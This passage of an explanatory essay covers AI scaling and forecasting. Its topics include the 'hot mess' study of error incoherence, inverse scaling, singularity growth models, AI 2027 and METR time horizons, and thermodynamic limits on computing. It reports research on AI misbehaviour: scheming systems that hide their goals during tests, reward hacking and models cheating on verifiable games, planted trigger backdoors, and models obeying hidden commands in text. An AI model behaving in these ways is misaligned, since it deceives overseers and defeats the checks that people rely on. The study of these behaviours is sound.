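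Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced the impressions with a standard calculation from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

If bathroom scales read 3 kilograms too heavy every morning, their error is all bias. If another set reads 3 kilograms too heavy on half the mornings and 3 too light on the rest, its average is right and its error is all variance. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases. The team defined a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means that the model always fails in the same way and 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction.

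The researchers usually ran each model at least 30 times on every question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which let them compare models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

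Longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent errors in every setting. Hard questions take longer, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Runs with above-median reasoning length were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Length still may not cause the inconsistency, since some questions may have more answers that a long argument can make plausible.

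Larger models made more consistent errors on easy exam questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. Inconsistency rose most clearly in an artificial task, in which small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

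Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks would probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They argued that the prospect of such accidents makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

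### Whether inconsistency makes AI less dangerous

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, rejected most of this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that error-incoherence is a ratio and so doesn't measure how much error there is. By that measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also read the results on size differently, saying that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. Finally, he argued that the small networks in the artificial task were biased because they lacked ability, and that their bias therefore doesn't show how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

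Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He said that two of the three main comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence, although one of those two was the survey. He agreed about the broken model. He also said the framework doesn't ignore scheming, because a system that schemes against its users would count as biased under the definition. His main disagreement with RobertM was about method. He expects "empirical scaling law-like measurements" to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because scaling laws for loss have often held from toy systems up to capable ones. Another member of the team conceded in the same discussion that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment. The revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as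 inconsistent, and the revised paper replaces "incoherence" with the narrower term "error-incoherence".

RobertM's objection to the ratio is correct, and it limits what we can infer about danger from the measurements. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has 0.005 and 0.015. The successor's incoherence has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, but it is safer because both kinds of error have fallen. The ratio would rise by the same amount if the squared bias stayed at 0.10 and the variance tripled, but that successor would be worse than the original model. Inconsistent systems can also be dangerous. A comment in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that humans sabotage themselves and still control the fate of gorillas.

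Sohl-Dickstein's answer about scheming also has a gap, because a scheming system would count as biased only if the test caught it acting on its real goal. A system that hid its goal would give the right answers in an exam. Hägele and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with a well-defined target. They believe none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing, and they write that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the reward is badly specified, which is the case Gao and colleagues studied.

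### When the trend reverses

If larger models did worse at something, that would be an obvious warning. In 2022, researchers offered up to $250,000 for examples of this in a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that they received 99 entries and tested them on models trained with between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Eleven entries won third prizes. None won a second or grand prize, partly because none convincingly demonstrated serious real-world consequences.

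One winning entry added "not" to ordinary quiz questions. Small models scored at about chance when asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon. Larger models had learned that beagles are dogs but failed to account for the "not", so they scored worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues call this a distractor task, in which a model becomes able to do an easier, similar task before it can do the real one. Other entries exploited memorised phrases, human reasoning errors copied from the training text, or examples that happened to suggest the wrong rule.

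Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still got steadily worse with size. Six got worse and then better, and one improved throughout. When the researchers added a single worked example to the prompt, none of the four still got steadily worse. The recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest PaLM still scored no better than the smallest. Results from GPT-4 were also mixed.

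| Task | Models in the contest | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a valid conclusion from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% | GPT-4 almost perfect |
| Choose the fact that would help explain an event | Fell below chance | PaLM still declining; GPT-4 did well |
| End a famous quotation with a different word | Fell below chance | GPT-4 worse than every GPT-3 model |
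| Ignore a command hidden in the text | Improved, then got worse | PaLM still declining |

These reversals are a serious problem for extrapolation. The contest covered five orders of magnitude of computing, and increasing it by a further factor of five reversed most of the trends. A power law can only rise or only fall, so a researcher who fits one to the declining part of a U-shaped curve will predict the wrong direction. The hidden-command task is more worrying because models improved up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations and then got worse, as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. A developer who had tested only small models would have expected the problem to go away.

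Researchers keep finding new cases in which scaling up can make models worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of image question on which larger models sometimes did worse in at least three of four model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a case closer to safety. Researchers repeatedly trained models on their own answers, then tested how readily they complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose more in larger models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it came close to the maximum the tests could record, so the tests could hardly show whether a still larger model would be worse.

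### What a safety scaling law needs

A scaling law for safety needs a quantity that researchers can measure in small systems and that keeps its meaning in large ones. Scores from a human or AI judge may lose their meaning once the system is more capable than the judge, because a high score may then show only that the judge missed a fault. Tegmark's later attempt to estimate how often oversight will fail faces the same problem.

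Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by building tasks whose right answers they know in advance. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain decisions made by executable rules, so a program could calculate the true reward exactly. Training against a deliberately over-generous checker lowered the true reward in every repetition. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five leading models on games where researchers could verify cheating, and found that most cheated more as the tasks got harder. That complicates any scaling law based on a fixed set of tasks, since people give more capable systems harder work.

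*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to correct a fault, instead of how often the fault appears. The researchers decided in advance how they would interpret the results, then estimated how the computing needed changes with the number of parameters *N*. For risky dispositions it grew as *N*<sup>0.48</sup>, so a model ten times larger would need about three times the computing. For truthfulness the exponent was −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.22, so it is unclear whether the computing needed rises or falls with size. The slopes also steepened as models got larger, and the researchers describe their lines as summaries of the data, without claiming that a power law holds across the range.

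They also planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. When the people correcting the model knew the trigger, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every size. When they didn't know it, most attempts failed to reach the target, and the researchers could not estimate an exponent.

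## Does AI progress run away to infinity, as some growth equations say?

Scaling laws contain no dates, so they can't show by themselves how fast AI will progress. A different kind of power law relates a quantity's growth rate to its current size. If growth speeds up enough as the quantity gets larger, the equation gives an infinite value at a definite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. Several forecasts of runaway AI progress use equations like this. The best-known early example was about human population and put the singularity on 13 November 2026.

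### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, might grow faster as their numbers rose. If *N* is the number of people, their equation amounts to

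$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a\,N^{1+k}.$$

Growth per person is then *aN*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *k* is zero, the population grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. It becomes enormous but is never infinite. When *k* is above zero, the percentage itself rises with the population. Dividing both sides by *N*<sup>1+*k*</sup> and integrating from a starting population *N*<sub>0</sub> gives

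$$\frac{1}{N^{k}}=\frac{1}{N_0^{k}}-k\,a\,t.$$

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kaN*<sub>0</sub><sup>*k*</sup>). At that moment 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup> is zero, so *N* is infinite. When *k* = 1, each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

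When fitted to the population estimates, the formula had a *k* of almost exactly 1 and reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. It typically missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent. The .87 corresponds to around 13 November, but the margin of error makes the exact day meaningless. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster chose the day as a joke because it was his birthday.

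The formula matched world population well for decades. A historian interviewed by Gibbs dates its failure to about 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and then fell by half, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Because the population grew faster in the 1960s than the formula required, it rose above the curve, which took about 25 years to catch up. Anyone judging the formula by its fit would have kept trusting it for a generation after its central assumption failed.

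After that, the formula's predictions quickly diverged from the actual population. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, when just under 8 billion were alive. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the current population as about 8.3 billion. Hart (2026) notes in *News just in* that the population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, which is ordinary exponential growth. Women now have 2.2 children on average, compared with five in 1960.

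Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation doesn't allow for this, but the paper discusses it at length. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady, and calculates that this would require halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. By his account, von Foerster meant to show that people should limit population growth before the planet's limits did, and that past data can't predict a system that adapts. The defence is convincing, since the subtitle of von Foerster's paper includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown". It also counts against later writers who use a close fit to history as evidence that a singularity is coming.

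### From people to machines

The blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, applied the equation to AI in a 2019 essay that he labelled very speculative. He credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano. They explained the long acceleration as a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. In their account, the loop broke around 1960 because growing wealth no longer led families to have more children. Machines such as tractors didn't repair it because they replaced workers without producing new ideas. An AI that could do research, even one no cleverer than a human, would let people turn money into researchers again. Output would then pay for more AI, whose ideas would raise output further.

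Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested the idea on the value of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He illustrates the loop with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If the first three double, so does output. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold.

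Roodman also let chance events, such as plagues, push growth up or down. The fitted model made infinity almost certain, though he had hoped the randomness would make it merely possible. It gave a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and put the probability of never reaching infinity at 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That probability allows for random events and imprecise fitting, but it depends on the equation having the right form. Roodman's own checks cast doubt on the form. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecasts with what followed, growth was far higher than forecast in the nineteenth century and slower than forecast after 1990.

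Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working at some point, because inventions take time to spread, resources run down, and computing has physical limits. In one version, where growth used up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy may be unstable and that AI is the most likely cause of another great acceleration.

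Standard growth theory supports Alexander's account of why the acceleration stopped. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a review by a colleague, explains that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, and argues that growth theory and falling birth rates together explain both this and the earlier acceleration. The case for an AI singularity therefore depends less on ten thousand years of data than on whether AI can make up for the shortfall in human researchers.

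### The chain reaction

AI writers took a second growth model from nuclear physics. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If each split causes *m* further splits on average, then after *g* generations the number of splits in each generation is

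$$N_g=N_0\,m^{g}.$$

Below *m* = 1 the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows. Fermi's team ran the pile at about 1.0006, where the reaction doubles about every 1,150 generations. At 0.9994 it would halve in the same time. Yudkowsky argued that a gradual cause can therefore have a sudden effect. Workers had added many layers of bricks without starting a self-sustaining reaction, and then a small addition was enough. By his reasoning, people could learn little from decades of slow AI progress about what happens once each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to more than one further improvement of similar size.

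The analogy explains why there might be a threshold, but it doesn't imply a singularity. A constant *m* above 1 gives exponential growth. To reach infinity at a finite date, growth needs another condition, such as generations that keep getting shorter. The length of a generation also matters a great deal in practice. Fermi's pile doubled its output only about every two minutes because a small share of neutrons come out seconds late, which made the reaction easy to control. For AI, a generation includes the time needed to train and test a new system.

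Fermi also had measurements that AI forecasters lack. His team counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

A simple model shows what an equivalent measurement would involve. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that their output rises in proportion to their ability, and that each doubling of ability takes *c* times as much research as the last. After a doubling, the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes *c*/2 times as long. If *c* is 1.8, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and the process has a singularity. If *c* is 2.2, each takes 10 per cent more time, and progress slows down. A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly improvements get harder to find. The forecaster also needs to check two of the model's assumptions by finding out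 how much of the research AI can do, and whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

Early evidence gave little support to anyone expecting AI to speed up such work in a fast loop. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with access to internal evidence concluded that AI was speeding up research at the company considerably. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators saw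 no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate also measures a speed, while a singularity depends on how the speed changes. If AI tools doubled the pace of research once and then gave no further boost, progress would continue at twice the old rate and never run away. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explicitly makes superintelligence within a year, a naive extrapolation, conditional on the acceleration compounding. Testing whether it is compounding would take several estimates made in the same way over time. A single estimate with a range from 1.3 to 3 isn't enough, though it is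 strong evidence against the view that AI contributes little to AI research.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The most widely read forecast to use a singularity was *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they presented it as plausible and supported it with a simulation.

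The simulation relied on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers measure how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If the horizon is two hours, that is how long the task would take a human expert, and the model usually finishes much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the experts are as unfamiliar with the material as a new contractor would be.

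*AI 2027*'s authors used the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. They set it at 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40 per cent of their probability to ordinary exponential growth and another 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. On that curve, all the doublings that will ever happen take

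$$4.5\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}.$$

The horizon *H* after *t* months is then

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6},$$

which has the same form as von Foerster's solution and becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code behind the forecast. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent. The starting horizon has no effect on it. A Reddit user had replaced the 15 minutes with 15 *nanoseconds*, and the most likely date for a superhuman programmer still came out in 2026. The forecasters' definition of such a programmer also matters less than it seems to. One of them required a horizon of six weeks and another a horizon of ten years. Counting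 2,000 working hours to a year, the second is 80 times longer, but on this curve the AI reaches it less than eight months after the first. With a fixed doubling time, the gap would be 28 months.

Much of the result therefore depended on the 10 per cent, which the forecasters had treated as certain. They argued, among other things, that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two days. titotal doubted this, because AI models learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. The simulation added the effect of AI speeding up AI research separately, to every curve, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI at between 3 and 30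 per cent.

The preferred version of the forecast began with the date when AI would match the best human on a set of research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to test scores, but titotal found that the program never used it. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates by hand. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said the fit had informed those judgements, though the dates differed a lot from the fitted ones. Readers who saw the curve could easily have mistaken a personal estimate for a result calculated from data.

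titotal's simplest test was to fit two curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit almost perfectly. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. METR's researchers had tried a curve with a singularity on the data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fit much better.

Lifland read the critique for errors before it appeared and accepted several points. He agreed to drop one argument for the faster curve and acknowledged that a widely shared graph labelled as the group's prediction didn't represent the model. A revised version of the simulation treated the 10 per cent as uncertain. But he defended the model as the least bad one available, and said publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside assessment, welcomed the scrutiny but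 found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Forecasts of a new process can't always match past data closely, but a forecaster whose main constant has little support from data should at least show how the answer changes with it, which *AI 2027* originally didn't do.

### The horizons in 2026

Progress since then has been fast. METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* found that by early 2026 they were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year, but projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for the model released two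 and a half months earlier.

The 95 per cent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than three and a half doublings above the lower, so the uncertainty covers a year of progress even at the faster pace. METR had too few long tasks to narrow the interval, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test could therefore no longer measure the long horizons, where curves with and without a singularity differ most.

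Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans also causes problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the horizon may partly reflect models passing through this easier range. An infinite horizon would mean only that a model's success rate never fell below the chosen level, however long the task. The model could still work at a limited speed.

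METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to study is part of research, so this weakness could slow the feedback loop even while coding improves.

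The *AI 2027* team nevertheless brought its forecasts forward that month. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that they all expected such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Their model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. They called for an industry-wide pause.

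The new forecast does not depend on a singularity. One of the team's methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and still predicts such an AI by the end of 2027. Its other simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods draw on the same company's recent record, including its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. If that record overstates the change, all the dates will be too early.

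## What do the laws of physics say about how capable machines can become?

Von Foerster's equation reached infinity because nothing in it represented a limit. Physics does limit computing, and the limit that writers on AI cite most often concerns heat. Some have used this limit to argue that machines can go far beyond the human brain, and others to argue that progress will slow soon after machines match the brain.

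### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release at least this much heat:

$$E=k\,T\ln 2.$$

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

The argument rests on entropy, which measures how many different states a system could be in. Before the erasure, a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it always holds a 0, so two possible states have become one. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain what the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and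 entropy. The Landauer limit is the energy equivalent of one bit at that rate. The amount is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement, in which physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead that could sit in either of two positions.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing that power by the Landauer limit gives at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, who was estimating how much computing power it would take to match a brain, asked two physicists if this figure could serve as a ceiling. Riedel was convinced it could, as long as a digital computer can imitate the brain's way of computing without much extra work. He expected the true figure to be far lower, because cells spend most of their energy on upkeep. In Open Philanthropy's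 *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepted the ceiling as a first pass, though he said no physics journal would publish it and a rigorous version would be a large research project. Used this way, the bound can refute claims that the brain does vastly more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, and it requires no theory of how the brain works.

Computers can also avoid some erasures. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this idea to Charles Bennett, who in 1973 began studying how to make the steps of a calculation reversible. An adder that outputs only "5" loses the information about whether its inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If it also keeps one of the inputs, it loses nothing and could run backwards. A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it, and then undo the calculation to clear its memory without erasing anything.

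Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves energy, because anyone who wants to use the machine again must erase what it has stored. Riedel replies that most interesting calculations produce far more intermediate results than inputs and outputs. Bennett's method clears the intermediate results by reversing the steps that produced them, so Riedel seems to be right that most of the saving survives. The saving makes little practical difference yet, since today's computers lose far more heat in other ways.

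In 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, used quantum mechanics to derive a limit on a computer's speed, which the Landauer limit doesn't restrict. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If a computer could turn one kilogram of matter entirely into energy, the limit would be about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, but the computer would be a fireball at a billion degrees. The bound is therefore of almost no use to a chip designer.

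### Room above the brain

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek didn't need any of these numbers to argue in 2014 that no physical law prevents machines from outthinking brains. Brains exist, so physics permits at least that much intelligence. They are also very unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking, because evolution built them under restrictions that engineers can ignore. A brain has to run on the food our ancestors could find, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a chip. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as a town.

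People may still be unable to build something that physics permits. No known law forbids a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and researchers have looked for one for most of the time since they discovered superconductivity in 1911. Physics also permits both machines that obey their operators and machines that deceive them. Hawking and his co-authors took their sense of urgency from recent technology, such as self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

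### How far the brain is from the limit

In late 2021, Yudkowsky called the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit" (quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, 2023). He based this on the thousands of ions, or charged atoms, that the brain must pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire again. He concluded that an AI much more efficient than a brain was possible in principle.

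Jacob Cannell, an engineer who had studied neuroscience and programmed graphics chips, disagreed. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), he estimated that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size. This difference matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of a million, hardware could keep improving by that factor after machines match the brain, and an AI that designed its own chips might make those improvements quickly. But if the brain is already close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will have been made by the time a machine matches it.

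Cannell's calculation began with reliability. Heat jostles atoms and can flip a bit by accident. If an energy barrier *E* holds the bit in place, the chance of an accidental flip is about

$$e^{-E/kT}.$$

If the energy barrier that holds a bit in place is only as high as the Landauer limit, the chance of an error is exactly one half, which makes the bit useless. The limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, a unit for energies on the scale of single electrons. Raising the barrier to 0.1 electronvolts cuts the chance of an error to one or two in a hundred. Cannell put the energy of a dependable bit at about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the Landauer limit.

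He then pictured a wire as a row of tiles, each a nanometre long, and assumed that a bit uses up this energy at every tile it crosses. That comes to roughly 10<sup>−19</sup> joules per nanometre. The brain has about 10<sup>18</sup> nanometres of wiring, or a million kilometres, and he assumed that it carries about ten bits a second. The power needed is

$$10\times10^{18}\times10^{-19}=1\text{ watt}.$$

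The synapses, where one neuron passes a signal to another, needed up to another watt. In Cannell's model, each synapse multiplies the signal by a stored number, with a precision of about 8 bits. Doing this with a flow of charged particles takes about 100,000 particles, because fewer would be too noisy. He put the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which left little room for improvement. The tile model also gave roughly the right energy for the wires in real chips, and Cannell counted this as strong support.

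### Reliability, wires and cooling

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) challenges each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover energy from the barrier when it erases the bit. Similarly, someone who holds a door shut with a heavy weight can later lower the weight gently and get back most of the work of lifting it. Only the Landauer amount has to become heat, even for very reliable erasure. A paper that Cannell had cited for the higher figure makes the same point one section later. Cannell replied that all conventional computers throw this energy away, and that almost nobody is trying to build computers that recover it.

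DaemonicSigil also objected that physics doesn't require multiplication to use a flow of charged particles. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then discarding them means erasing 16 bits, which takes at least about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's method needed about 6,000. Cannell replied that the low figure left out the wiring and reliable switches that any real multiplier would need.

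The wires were the weakest part of Cannell's case, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free. Steven Byrnes, the physicist who works on brain-like AI, explained why real wires fall so far short of this in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose more than they need to by a factor of about

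$$\left(\frac{500}{0.7}\right)^{2}\approx 500{,}000.$$

To recover that loss, engineers would have to put a microscopic voltage converter beside each of a chip's billions of transistors, or invent a switch that works at a much lower voltage. Byrnes knew of laboratory prototypes and thought no law of physics ruled out either device, but he didn't expect to see either in commercial chips soon. He also showed that ordinary circuit theory, applied to today's chips, predicts losses close to those of the tile model. The agreement Cannell had counted as support therefore didn't favour his theory over the standard one.

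Another physicist, who works on nanoelectronics, applied the tile model to an off-the-shelf coaxial cable. Over 100 metres, the cable turns about nine-tenths of a 1-watt, 5-gigahertz signal into heat. How much information can get through depends on the strength of the remaining signal relative to the thermal noise, and the standard formula gives about 160 billion bits a second. This works out to 0.05 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules). The lowest figure in Cannell's model was about 10 femtojoules, 200 times as much.

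Cannell replied that he had never offered his figure as a lower bound for every method of sending a signal, and that working coaxial equipment uses between 1 and 5 femtojoules. He added that the tiles should be longer in thicker wires, to match the distance an electron travels between collisions. This change made the model fit the cable better but weakened the argument, because a model whose tile length can change to suit the wire can't rule out a better wire, even if it describes existing ones well.

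Cannell had also calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width, running at the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. But his formula applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain, and fans or pumped liquid cool computers. A critic pointed out that shorter wires would also produce less heat in Cannell's own model. Cannell answered that a smaller object has less surface through which a coolant can remove heat. That is a real difficulty for engineers, but how serious it is depends on the coolant, which his calculation left out.

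### The prize and the change of limit

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had found Cannell's case persuasive enough to give a talk on it, and he wanted experts to check it. In April 2023 he announced a contest for this in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He wasn't convinced by DaemonicSigil's post, and thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might break the limits.

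More than a hundred comments followed. In July Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, the nanoelectronics physicist and Ege Erdil, who later helped find the faulty error bars in the Chinchilla paper. Cannell put up part of the money. By then Gietelink Oldenziel had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued Cannell's ideas about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers. He judged the entries as a layman, on whether they brought new technical arguments, so the awards don't settle who was right about the physics.

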